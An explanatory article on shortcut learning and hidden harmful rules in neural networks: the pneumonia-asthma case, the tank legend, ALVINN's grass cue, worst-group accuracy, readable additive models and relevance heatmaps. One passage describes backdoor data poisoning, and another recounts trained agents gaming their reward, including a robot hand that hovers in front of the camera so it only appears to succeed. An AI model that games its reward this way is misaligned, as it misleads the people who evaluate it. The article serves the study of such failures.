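# Hidden harmful rules found by looking inside neural networks trained on ordinary data

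## What is a hidden harmful rule, and why does test accuracy not show it?

A neural network is a computer program, or model, that learns a task from examples. Its builders label the examples with the right answers, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model until its answers match the labels. The model learns whatever regularities in the examples help it match them. A hidden harmful rule is a learned regularity that gives wrong or harmful outputs in the intended use but that the model's test score does not expose. Researchers have found such rules in models trained on patient records, photographs, medical scans and text, and many of those models scored very well.

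### Training and testing

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. Each unit in the next layer multiplies those numbers by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple mathematical function to the sum and passes the result on. The last layer gives the answer, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat. The weights start out random, so the first answers are useless. The training software then feeds in an example, measures how far the answer is from the label (the "loss"), and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. It repeats this with one example after another, many thousands of times.

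The quantity that training pushes down is the average loss over all n examples:

(1/n) × Σ loss(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its label and h(xᵢ) the network's answer. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) describes minimising this average, called empirical risk minimisation, as the common practice for training deep networks. The formula compares answers with labels and has no term for the reasons behind the answers. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) points out that a network learning to tell water birds from land birds receives only pictures and labels, with no information about what makes a bird a water bird. The network can therefore learn any rule that lowers the average.

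Nobody writes down the rule that a network learns in training. Rich Caruana, who has worked on machine learning for health care since the 1990s, described the process in a Microsoft Research podcast (2018). Ten million records go in and ten million weights come out, with no account of which patterns the software learned. Anyone who has the weights could work through the sums by hand, very slowly. But reading the weights one by one reveals very little, because a single regularity usually involves many weights, each of which usually plays a part in several regularities. Even small networks have this problem. Waibel, in *ALVINN*, counts 3,994 weights in a network from around 1991 that steered a van from a picture of only 960 pixels.

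Since builders cannot read the rule, they judge the model by its results. Before training, they set aside part of the collected data as a test set, usually by random draw, and afterwards they score the finished model on it. This guards against memorisation, because a network that had merely stored its training examples would do badly on new ones. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test examples that the model gets right. Many medical models output a risk instead of a yes or no, and researchers often score these by AUC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"). AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly drawn positive case, such as a patient who died, than to a randomly drawn negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Both accuracy and AUC are averages over the test set, and researchers who rely on them assume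 that the test set represents the world outside it.

In *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana (2017) described to an audience a state-of-the-art model trained on a million patients with thousands of good clinical features, which reaches an AUC of 0.95 on its test set. He asked whether it was safe to use on real patients, and answered that it was not, unless a human expert could first understand the model and edit it.

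### Landmines

The same slides, dated August 16, 2017, contain the line "Most data has unexpected landmines", and "landmine" has been a nickname for hidden rules since. Caruana had probably used the word in speech before that, since Communications of the ACM credits him with it in a report on a scientific meeting held in Boston that February. His claim has since become stronger. By 2022 the slide read "Every dataset has flaws" (Caruana 2022, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*), and in a 2024 interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal he said that every model ever trained on medical data has half a dozen things wrong with it. Nobody can have checked every model, but Caruana has examined many, so his estimate deserves some weight, though less than an actual count would.

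Other researchers study the same problem under different names, which Steinmann and colleagues try to organize. They call a correlation spurious if it links the label to a part of the input that doesn't matter to the task as people intend it, even if the correlation is perfect. A spurious correlation becomes a shortcut when a model bases its decisions on it. An older name for this is the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) recounts that Hans was responding to involuntary cues in his trainer's body language, which the trainer didn't know he was giving. Hans could not answer when he could not see the questioner's face. Researchers now run a similar test on networks, called ablation, in which they remove a cue and see whether the answers change.

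Some hidden rules accurately describe the data. In the best-known case, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other patients because doctors treated them sooner and more aggressively, and a model learned that asthma means low risk. Caruana (2017) argues in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that whether this is an error depends on who is using the model. An insurer should use the pattern to estimate how much money to set aside, but a hospital should not use it to decide whom it can safely send home, because patients sent home would lose the treatment that produced the pattern. In the 2024 interview, he gave a more extreme example. If a hospital gives daily aspirin to every patient with certain kinds of heart disease, no model can learn from its records what would happen to those patients without aspirin, and a larger test set from the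 same hospital would not help.

Other rules exist only because of how the data was collected. Steinmann and colleagues imagine a photographer whose signature appears on all the pictures of water birds and on none of the land birds. A real case comes from a 2017 competition to identify fish in photographs taken on fishing boats. Gidi Shperber, a contestant, adapted an existing image network called VGG and seemed to have solved the problem almost at once, but the network failed on the validation set that scored submissions because one could predict the type of fish from the boat. The essayist Gwern retells the case in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. Outside tests like this one are good at exposing such rules, since the same signature or boat seldom appears in data from elsewhere. A rule based on a true pattern is harder to catch this way. If the next hospital also rushes its asthmatics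 into intensive care, the asthma rule will pass there too.

A third kind comes from the scoring. Gwern's essay lists many examples, mostly from systems that learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. In 2017, Popov and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to stack toy bricks and rewarded it partly for raising the underside of a brick. The arm learned to flip the brick over, which raises the underside without stacking anything. In an experiment by Christiano and colleagues the same year, the reward came from a second network that predicted human judgements, and a robot hand learned to hover between the camera and its target so that it only appeared to have reached it. More representative data would not fix either fault, because the score itself was wrong. A better learner would have exploited it more thoroughly, which is why Gwern worries more about loopholes than about skewed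 data.

These kinds overlap. One could also call the asthma rule a loophole, since the hospital cared about who needed treatment, but the researchers scored their models on how well they predicted who died. The division is still useful because each kind has a different remedy. A true pattern requires someone who knows how the model will be used, an artefact requires data from elsewhere, and a loophole requires a different score.

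These rules differ from backdoors, which attackers create deliberately. An attacker adds doctored examples to the training data, such as photographs with a small sticker in the corner and a false label, so that the network learns to give the false answer whenever the sticker appears. Steinmann and colleagues class this "data poisoning" as a deliberate spurious correlation, and inside the network a backdoor and a landmine may look much alike. But an attacker knows the backdoor's trigger and can choose when to use it, whereas nobody planted the landmine, and it goes off whenever its cue appears in ordinary use. Testing misses the backdoor because the test images don't contain the attacker's sticker, so nothing triggers it. The landmine's cue does appear in the test images, where relying on it raises the score. Researchers sometimes plant shortcuts to find out whether a detection method can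 locate them. These are deliberate, like backdoors, but otherwise resemble landmines.

### How a shortcut earns a high score

A small calculation shows how much a test can miss. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, half positive (showing a disease, for example) and half negative. An irrelevant cue, such as a mark from one particular scanner, appears in 95% of the positives and 5% of the negatives. The model being tested ignores the disease and answers "positive" whenever the mark is there.

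| Group | Images | Model's answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, with mark | 4,750 | positive | 4,750 |
| Positive, without mark | 250 | negative | 0 |
| Negative, with mark | 250 | positive | 0 |
| Negative, without mark | 4,750 | negative | 4,750 |

The model gets 9,500 images right, an accuracy of 95%. Its AUC is also 0.95, the same figure as in Caruana's quiz. At a clinic where the mark is equally common in sick and healthy patients, the model would do no better than chance. If the mark appears in a share p of both groups, the model is right on a share p of the positives and a share 1 − p of the negatives, which averages to 50% whatever p is. A rival model that used the tissue itself and got 92% right would still get 92% right at the new clinic, provided the disease looked the same there. But a team that chose by test score would have rejected it, because it scored three points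 lower in the original comparison.

The test set doesn't reveal the harmful rule because it comes from the same pool of data as the training set, and a random split gives both parts the same cues in the same proportions. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that the problem also affects the validation set, which builders use to choose between versions of a model, so scores stay high through every stage of selection. They also describe simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to settle on the cue that is easiest to fit.

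Rules about small groups are even harder to notice from test accuracy. Suppose a model misjudges every member of a subgroup that makes up 2% of a 10,000-example test set. Those 200 errors lower accuracy by at most two points, and in practice by a little less, because a model without the rule would also have got some of those examples wrong. Builders put a difference that small down to a smaller dataset or an unlucky run. Usually they don't see a difference at all, because they have no copy of the model without the rule for comparison. And if the rule is a true pattern in the data, it doesn't lower accuracy at all. The asthmatics in the test set also received the good treatment, and they also survived. Caruana points out in his 2022 slides that a model gets high accuracy on the test set for predicting exactly these wrong things.

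Hanna Wallach, also of Microsoft Research, compared two models for Communications of the ACM. Both are 95% accurate, but the first makes its errors at random, while the second is perfect for white men and right only half the time for women and minorities. The second model can average 95% only if women and minorities together make up just a tenth of the test set. Its failure on these groups barely lowers the average because the dataset also underrepresents them.

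The obvious remedy is to score each group separately and report the lowest score, which is called worst-group accuracy. *Let Samples Speak* forms the groups by crossing the label with the suspect cue. This gives the four rows of the table above, where the worst-group accuracy is 0%. Results on real benchmarks are less extreme. *SAGE* (2026) compares training methods on Waterbirds, a standard research dataset of land birds and water birds on land and water backgrounds. A method called LfF has an average accuracy of 91.2% there, but a worst-group accuracy of 78.0%. The two measures can also rank methods differently. A method called DISC averages 93.8% and another called DFR averages 93.3%, a gap well within the variation between runs, but DISC's worst-group accuracy is 88.7%, compared with 92.9% for DFR.

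Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy across "pre-defined subgroups", in the words of *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), so someone has to define the subgroups first. That person must already suspect the scanner mark and then record whether each image has it. Delzer and Bender found that such labels are rarely available in practice and that labelling by hand is often infeasible. The automatic tool they tried, which clusters a model's decisions by the parts of the image that drove them, struggled with complex cues and very small groups. Trying every possible group is also largely impractical. The pneumonia records that Caruana worked with have 46 features per patient, which makes 1,035 pairs of features to cross before considering combinations of three, and a photograph does not come with a list of features at all.

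Accuracy is also hard to measure reliably on small groups. In a validation set of 200 images with the proportions above, each of the two failing groups would have about five images, so one lucky guess would raise the group's accuracy by about twenty points. Delzer and Bender also had so few minority examples in their validation data that choosing between models became unreliable.

### The tank detector and the road follower

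Researchers have for decades told a cautionary tale about a neural network that the US Army trained to find tanks hidden among trees. In the story, the network sorted the held-back photographs perfectly but failed on a fresh batch. Someone eventually noticed that all the tank pictures had been taken on cloudy days and all the pictures of empty woods on sunny ones, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead of finding tanks.

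The tank story probably never happened. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern collects several dozen tellings and finds that nearly every detail varies. The story is set in the 1960s, the 1980s or the Gulf War, and the tanks are American, Soviet or plywood. In some versions, the tanks were photographed in sunshine and the empty woods under clouds; in others, the photos differ in the time of day or in how a laboratory developed the film. None of the tellings leads back to a report of an experiment. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart called the story a "legend" in a 1992 article, but Hubert's book of the same year omits that word.

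Gwern's best guess is that the tank story began with a question from an audience member. Edward Fredkin, an early computer scientist, recalled in a 2013 email that he had attended a talk in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier on a network that picked out tanks, and had suggested that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. He did not mention anyone checking this. The talk may have concerned the work of Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who built a tank recogniser for aerial photographs in the early 1960s. Kanal remembered it as a success, good enough for the Army to classify the reports, and the team's preliminary studies had already described a processing step that removes overall brightness. The missing sources don't prove that the story is false, but people who tell it today can't name the model or the people who tested it.

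This mistake does happen in practice. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, had students photograph 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one box at a time and therefore one class at a time. Different bubbles formed in the alcohol on different days. The classifier did surprisingly well. Then a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that most affected the output, showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich was embarrassed to have made "the oldest mistake in the book". Inspection exposed this rule, although his short account gives no score and no test with the bubbles removed.

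Gwern nonetheless thinks the tank story exaggerates the danger, because models that move to new data usually lose some accuracy but seldom collapse. He cites a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros in which a car detector fell from 57% to 36% when they moved it from one collection of photographs to another. The detector was a support vector machine, an older type of model, and despite the bad drop it had plainly learned something about cars. Gwern's view is mostly compatible with Caruana's, because Gwern is asking whether whole systems turn out useless, while Caruana's landmines can exist in a system that works well for nearly everyone.

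Dean Pomerleau's doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), documents an early case. It describes ALVINN, the 3,994-weight network mentioned above, which took in a coarse camera image of the road and output a steering direction. ALVINN learned by copying a human driver for a few minutes. For one test, Pomerleau trained it on about two miles of a four-lane divided highway and let it drive. It drove about four miles, with a few small swerves at passing cars. Then it came to a bridge, where a concrete barrier replaced the grass along the left side of the road, and it swerved so sharply that the safety driver had to take over.

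Pomerleau drew the weights as a picture, with a light square for each positive weight and a dark one for each negative, and saw large weights running from the upper corners of the image. Grass from the median had filled the upper left corner throughout the training stretch, and the size of the patch was a good guide to steering. The bigger it looked, the further left the van had drifted and the more it needed to turn right. The network relied on the grass and largely ignored the middle and bottom of the image. On the 32 of his 180 test images that showed a guardrail, the average steering error was more than double the error on the full set. This was in effect a worst-group score, and Pomerleau could compute it because he knew from the swerve which group to look at.

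He first tried adding random speckle to the training images, a standard way to stop a network from relying on accidents of its data. This made things worse, because the speckle hid the thin lane markings but left the big patch of grass clearly visible. His second attempt worked. Three out of every four times it presented an image, the software added, recoloured or erased a whole patch, mostly towards the upper corners. After that training, the weights from the corners were small, and the network steered about as well on the guardrail images as on the rest. The van also crossed the same bridge during a 21.2-mile run, which ended when the width of the road changed. These results were strong evidence that the rule found in the weights had caused the earlier failure at the bridge.

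Retellings have changed or omitted some of these details. Scientific American's 2016 *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* says that the training took place on city streets and that Pomerleau found the cause by testing the network's responses to various images. It does not mention the weight diagrams.

In his thesis, Pomerleau also doubts that a longer training drive would have been enough. Over many miles of highway, the grass is a good guide and bridges are rare. Using the grass slightly improves the network's steering on thousands of images and causes large errors on only a handful, so it lowers the total error, which is what training minimises. Showing the network a few bridges would therefore not have taught it to ignore the grass.

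## What did models of pneumonia risk learn from patient records?

The asthma rule comes from a project to lower the cost of treating pneumonia. In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to identify patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which costs far less than a hospital stay. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the planned tool as a model that doctors would consult when they were unsure about sending a patient home, ideally by entering only a few findings. The project's clinicians wanted no more than about 1% of the patients in the model's low-risk group to die.

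### The network that nobody opened

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight kinds of model. Their data covered 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals in the late 1980s, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. Medical experts picked 46 facts about each patient, from age and blood pressure to X-ray findings. The team trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

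Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, trained the neural network. It was tiny by today's standards, with 63 inputs (17 of the 46 facts went in twice, once as a number and once as a range), eight hidden units and about 600 weights. He remembers it as the most accurate model anyone could train on the data, but the published error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other. Cooper and colleagues calculated these rates by counting how many of the patients each model ranked as safest had died. The team would have needed about 450,000 patients on average to reliably tell the other models apart from logistic regression, an older method that multiplies each fact by a single weight and adds up the results.

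A larger gap, with an AUC of 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression, came from a different group of patients. The 0.86 comes from *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005). The two results are easy to confuse because *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) mentions both in one paragraph.

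| | Data with the 2015 reanalysis | Data behind 0.86 against 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 14,199, all in hospital | 2,287, in hospital and at home |
| Period | 1987–1988 | 1991–1994 |
| Outcome predicted | death in hospital | death, emergency intensive care or a severe complication |
| Logistic regression, AUC | 0.843 | 0.774 |
| Neural network, AUC | about 0.02 higher | 0.863 |

Even on the smaller dataset, the gap probably overstates the network's advantage. Logistic regression scored 0.828 there when the team trained it on 1,200 patients but 0.774 when they used 1,601, perhaps because of how they selected its variables. A rule learner scored 0.851.

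The rule learner searches the records for rules such as "if the patient is under 23 and has enough oxygen in the blood, predict low risk". A friend of Caruana's at another university was running it on the same data as the network, and it found the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. At the next project meeting, the doctors said the pattern was probably real, even though they considered asthma a serious risk factor. People with asthma watch their breathing, so they notice trouble early. They already have a doctor, and hospitals treat them as high-risk cases, often in intensive care. Caruana said in the Microsoft Research podcast that the asthmatics' chance of dying was almost half that of other patients.

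This account comes mostly from what Caruana and his co-authors wrote and said later. The asthma rule does not appear in the 1995 or 1997 paper, although the later reanalysis found the same pattern in the data. The doctors' explanation is plausible, but it was an expert guess. The team could not check it against the records because the 46 facts include neither how long patients waited before seeking help nor what treatment they received. Caruana and colleagues (2015) state the explanation as fact, but in 2017 Caruana wrote that asthmatics "probably" went straight to hospital.

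The team decided not to use the neural network on patients. Caruana assumed that it had learned the asthma rule too, but he thought he could fix that. Caruana and colleagues list several fixes, such as retraining without the asthmatics or relabelling them all as deaths. Caruana was scared that the network might have learned similar rules that the rule learner had missed, since he would have had no warning of them. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive care and survived more often, the network would recommend sending them home. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it.

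Nobody saw the asthma rule in the neural network itself. The team saw it in a different model and reasonably inferred that the neural network, which was more accurate and trained on the same records, must have learned it too. They could have easily checked by changing the asthma entry from "no" to "yes" for a few patients and seeing whether the predicted risk fell, but the 1997, 2005 and 2015 papers report no such check. It would have settled the question about asthma but not helped with Caruana's larger worry, because people would only think to change a column they already suspected.

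### A model made of curves

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a glass-box model, meaning one built so that a person can read what it learned. Its formula is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the probability of death, p. The function g turns p into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale on which we can add separate risks. β₀ is the baseline. Each curve fⱼ gives the points to add or subtract for one fact, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs. Statisticians invented such generalized additive models in the 1980s, usually with smooth curves. Caruana's group instead builds the curves from many small decision trees, so they can also have sudden steps.

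The software fits the single curves first, then searches the remaining errors for important pairs of variables. The final model keeps 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, for 56 terms in all. One pair combines age with cancer. Risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest. Adding an age curve to a cancer curve could not express this pattern. The team repeated the training on 100 random resamples of the data and drew the spread of the results as error bars around each curve.

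The model predicts a patient's risk by adding points for each feature to a baseline and converting the total to a probability. Because 10.86% of patients died, the baseline is about −2.1. A 40-year-old gets −0.27 points from the age curve, so if everything else about the patient is average, the total is about −2.4, or a risk of 8.5%. An 86-year-old gets +0.35, which makes the risk about 15%. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point, and each point multiplies the odds of dying by e, or about 2.7.

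The additive model was readable without being less accurate on the pneumonia data. It had an AUC of 0.854 without pairs and 0.857 with them, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests (large collections of decision trees whose predictions are combined). The differences are small, and the 2015 comparison did not include a newly trained neural network. Caruana (2024) wrote more generally, in the abstract for a later talk, *The Unexpected Success of GlassBox Learning with Tabular Data*, that readable models need not be less accurate than black boxes on tabular data (records laid out in rows and columns).

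### What the curves showed

The asthma curve sloped downwards, as Caruana had expected. So did the curves for chronic lung disease and for a history of chest pain, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected that early, aggressive care was again the cause, but said someone should investigate before editing those curves. In later talks, Caruana added heart disease to the list and said it looked even more protective than asthma. A patient who had a heart attack last year calls an ambulance at the first odd feeling in the chest, and the emergency room sees them first.

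The chest-pain curve is easier to read than to explain. In the 1997 paper, what appears to be the same column is called "pleuritic chest pain", a sharp pain on breathing in that pneumonia itself can cause. If it is the same column, it describes the current illness, and the explanation about worried heart patients may not apply.

Other curves reflected how the hospital database stored its numbers. Heart rate was zero for 91% of the patients, and none had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, the range that includes nearly every healthy adult. The people who compiled the database had entered zero for any normal value. They also entered zero when the medical record did not mention a measurement, so a zero can mean either "normal" or "not recorded". This would matter if a hospital used the model on patients whose actual pulse it had recorded, because a rate of 80 falls in a part of the curve with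 no training data.

Most patients also have a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of waste in the blood that rises when the kidneys fail, and the model gives them a lower risk. Caruana and colleagues take this to mean that doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. But given how the database works, some of those patients may have had the test and a normal result. Either way, the model may have learned something about doctors' habits as well as about kidneys. In his 2022 slides, Caruana recommends giving missing values their own code, rather than filling them in with estimates before training, so that any such effect shows up on the curve.

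The age curve is flat from 18 to 50, climbs slowly until about 66 and then climbs steeply, with small jumps at 67 and 86. It falls above 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may explain the jump at 67, since it changes people's activity and health insurance. They suggest that the jump at 86 may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or may be an accident of fitting, since the error bars are wide there. They think the drop after 100 is probably not real, because the data contain very few people that old. An additive model shows these patterns, but someone still has to work out which come from biology, medical practice or chance.

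A model can also have too many curves for anyone to read them all. In a second study in the same paper, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. It used 3,956 facts about each of 195,901 patients and had over 4,000 terms. Its AUC of 0.783 equalled that of the best black-box model they tried. In the paper, they examined three patients and the six terms that raised each one's risk most, instead of going through every curve. That explains those three predictions but could easily miss a harmful curve that applies to other patients.

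### Why deleting the asthma column does not help

An insurer can use the asthma pattern as it stands, but hospital staff deciding whom to admit need to know the chance that a patient will die if sent home. The 14,199 records don't directly measure this, because every patient in them was hospitalized. To get around the problem, Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed in 1997 that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. If the doctors were right about asthma, that assumption fails for asthmatics. A trial that sent patients home at random would supply the missing data, but it would be unethical.

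The data behind the 0.86 result did include people treated at home, but Cooper and colleagues still had to make a similar assumption. They estimated in 2005 that following their network's recommendations could cut admissions from 59.2% to 42.6% of patients and save about $1.5 billion a year across the United States. This assumed that patients recommended for home treatment would have had the same outcomes at home, even if they had been treated in hospital. Of the 394 test patients recommended for home treatment, 132 had been treated in hospital. Cooper and colleagues called the estimate preliminary and stated the assumption. They did not mention the asthma rule, although Caruana was a co-author and asthma was one of the network's inputs.

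Caruana argues that deleting the asthma column and training again does not repair the model. The list of columns in the 1997 paper shows one reason. It contains ten diseases, including asthma, and a column that counts how many of the ten a patient has. Without the asthma column, a model can still work out who has asthma by subtracting the other nine diseases from the count. Even logistic regression could do this, by giving the count a negative weight and each of the other nine diseases a positive weight of the same size. If the count were deleted too, wheezing and chronic lung disease would still give weaker clues.

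Caruana therefore advises leaving suspect columns in during training, letting the model become "as biased as it can be", and editing it afterwards. The asthma curve then captures most of the asthma effect, so less of it is attributed to wheezing or the disease count. An editor can set the curve to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The software centres every curve to average zero over the training patients, so removing one does not raise or lower predictions overall.

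Editing has its own weak points. A zero curve treats a patient with asthma like an otherwise similar patient without it, though the doctors thought that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous. To draw a rising curve, the editor has to choose a height, and the records cannot supply one. Columns that overlap may also have shared the effect between them, so some of it could survive in other curves. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that adding or removing a column and retraining would change the shape of others. They demonstrate how to make the edit but do not test an edited model on patients. The old test set could not have judged it fairly, because it rewards the asthma rule, and a model that rates asthmatics as high-risk would probably lose accuracy there. (Deep networks have no separate curve to edit, and repairing them is a harder problem.)

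### Round numbers and treatment effects

In November 2025, Lengerich, Caruana and two colleagues published *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, a search for such patterns in the pneumonia records and in three generations of intensive-care data from a single hospital (MIMIC-II, III and IV). They again used additive models built from trees. In the pneumonia data, a history of chest pain lowered the odds of death by more than 30%, asthma by 20% and chronic lung disease by 18%, after adjustment for the other recorded facts. For an otherwise average patient, the asthma effect would reduce the risk of death from 10.9% to about 8.9%. This is much smaller than the near-halving Caruana described in the podcast, but he may have been comparing raw death rates, without adjusting for age and other illnesses.

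Many of the other oddities occurred at round numbers. Lengerich and colleagues explain how treatment thresholds can produce them. Suppose the risk to untreated patients rises smoothly with some blood measurement, and doctors start treatment when it passes a round number. If the treatment works, recorded deaths climb up to that number and then drop. The curve has a sharp step when every doctor follows the threshold exactly. When doctors follow it loosely, the step blurs into a hump, with the worst outcomes among patients just below the threshold. The team simulated both cases, then wrote two statistical tests to find steps and humps in real curves automatically. One test checks whether a curve with a jump fits the deaths better than a version with the jump smoothed out, and the other looks for places where the slope changes direction.

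The clearest example is blood sodium, which is normally between 135 and 145 milliequivalents per litre. The risk of death rises quickly above 145 but falls past 150, and patients above 155 die less often than patients at 145. This pattern appears in all three intensive-care datasets. A model that used it to set priorities would move care away from the patients with the most extreme sodium levels, who appear to survive because of that care.

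Here the researchers had evidence that was missing in the asthma case, because MIMIC-IV records treatments. Patients more often received water and electrolytes once their sodium passed 150. Creatinine, another sign of failing kidneys, shows a similar pattern. In MIMIC-IV the risk peaks at 3.5 milligrams per decilitre, a cut-off that two standard intensive-care scoring systems also use, and then falls as doctors use continuous dialysis more often. This supports the explanation that treatment causes the drop, but it is a correlation, since nobody varied the treatment on purpose. Lengerich and colleagues add that any accurate model trained on these data must have learned the sodium rule. Caruana made the same inference about his network in the 1990s, and for neural networks it has the same gap.

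Some of these patterns have changed with medical practice. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 shrank between the oldest intensive-care dataset and the newest, but a jump at 80 persisted. The drop in risk at high creatinine became stronger. A model trained on old records can therefore reflect treatment habits that the hospital has since abandoned, and a list of its known flaws will also go out of date.

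### A network with readable parts

Caruana's models were built from trees, but the same design also works with neural networks. In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) gave each input its own small network and added up the outputs. Training adjusts all the small networks together. Each network takes only one number as input, so a plot of its output against that number describes it completely. The team describes these plots as an exact account of how the model computes a prediction, whereas many explanation methods only approximate a network after training.

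Ordinary networks were poor at learning jagged curves. A unit needs a very large weight to make its output jump, and training tends to produce a smoother curve. Agarwal and colleagues therefore designed a unit that multiplies its input by eʷ instead of w, so that a weight of 5 gives a slope of about 148. On MIMIC-II, models with these units learned steps in the curves for bilirubin, a marker of liver trouble, and for a ratio that measures how well the lungs take up oxygen. Models with standard units learned smoother curves and scored about the same. Models with equal scores can therefore show different details, and someone looking for hidden rules cannot treat a smooth curve as proof that the data contain no jump.

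Restricting the network to one input at a time barely affected its performance on the intensive-care data. The additive network scored 0.830 for predicting death and an unrestricted network scored 0.832, a difference well within the variation between runs. This score is reported as the area under a precision-recall curve, so it is not directly comparable with the pneumonia figures. The restriction mattered more for California house prices, where the additive network's typical error was about 14% higher than the unrestricted network's. An additive network without pairs of inputs misses any effect that depends on two inputs together, such as age and cancer in the pneumonia model.

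Agarwal and colleagues also note that people can understand such a model only if they can understand its inputs. A doctor can judge a curve for age or blood sodium. But a model that used photographs of patients' lungs would need a separate curve for every pixel, and the brightness of a single pixel means nothing to a doctor.

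## How do researchers look inside a network to find such a rule?

An ordinary image network has no readable curves, so researchers have to work out after training what it bases its answers on. They can score how much each pixel contributed to an answer, or record the activity of the network's internal units and identify what those units respond to. Both approaches can mislead, so careful researchers also change something in the picture or the network and check whether the answer changes.

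### Passing the output back to the pixels

Sensitivity analysis, an early attribution method, measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The pixels it highlights may not be the ones that produced the output. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) tried it on a network that had learned to play the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The resulting sensitivity map was brighter around the ball than on it, because it marked the places where a ball would have changed the output most.

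Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed dividing up the output itself. Their method starts from f(x), the number that the network outputs for a class such as "horse", where a positive number means yes. It gives every pixel p a relevance Rₚ such that

Σ Rₚ = f(x)

A pixel with positive relevance counts as evidence for the class, and a pixel with negative relevance counts as evidence against it.

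The software begins at the output unit, whose relevance is f(x), and works backwards one layer at a time. It divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to how much each of them added to the unit's sum. If unit i has activity aᵢ and its connection to unit k has weight wᵢₖ, then unit i receives from unit k the amount

Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

The denominator sums over all the units that feed into k. A unit in the middle of the network usually feeds into several others, and its relevance is the total of what it receives from them. Every step passes on the full amount, so the pixel scores add up to the output.

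Suppose a very small network has two inputs, one for a patch of the picture that shows a horse and one for a patch that shows a photographer's tag, and both equal 1. Hidden unit A computes 1 × horse + 3 × tag = 4, and hidden unit B computes 2 × horse − 1 × tag = 1. Either unit would output 0 if its sum were negative. The network's output is A + 2B = 6.

A supplied 4 of that 6 and B supplied 2, so A has a relevance of 4 and B has a relevance of 2. A quarter of A's sum came from the horse and three quarters from the tag, so A passes 1 to the horse and 3 to the tag. B's sum of 1 was 2 from the horse plus −1 from the tag, so B passes 2 × 2/1 = 4 to the horse and 2 × (−1)/1 = −2 to the tag. The horse's total relevance is 5 and the tag's is 1, which add up to 6.

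Bach and colleagues warn that adding up to f(x) is not enough to show that a division is right, because many other divisions also do so, including meaningless ones. One common variant ignores negative contributions, so it passes all of B's relevance to the horse and none to the tag, and the totals become 3 and 3.

| | Horse patch | Tag patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, basic rule | 5 | 1 | 6 |
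| Relevance, positive contributions only | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Fall in output when the patch is set to 0 | 3 | 1 | – |

The tag would barely show on the first heatmap but would be as bright as the horse on the second. Neither heatmap fully matches what happens when someone removes a patch. The basic rule gave the horse a relevance of 5, but removing the horse lowers the output by only 3, from 6 to 3, because B's sum becomes −1 and the unit outputs 0. Relevance divides up an answer the network has already given, so it is a poor guide to the answer for a different picture.

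The basic rule also fails when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because it then divides by a number close to zero and the scores become enormous. Adding a constant to that number keeps the scores in bounds, but they no longer add up exactly to the output. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, used the constant anyway for one of their models because it gave the best heatmaps. To compare heatmaps, they scrambled each picture region by region, from the highest relevance to the lowest, and recorded how quickly the classifier's score fell. If a heatmap has found the regions that matter, the score falls faster than it does when regions are scrambled in random order.

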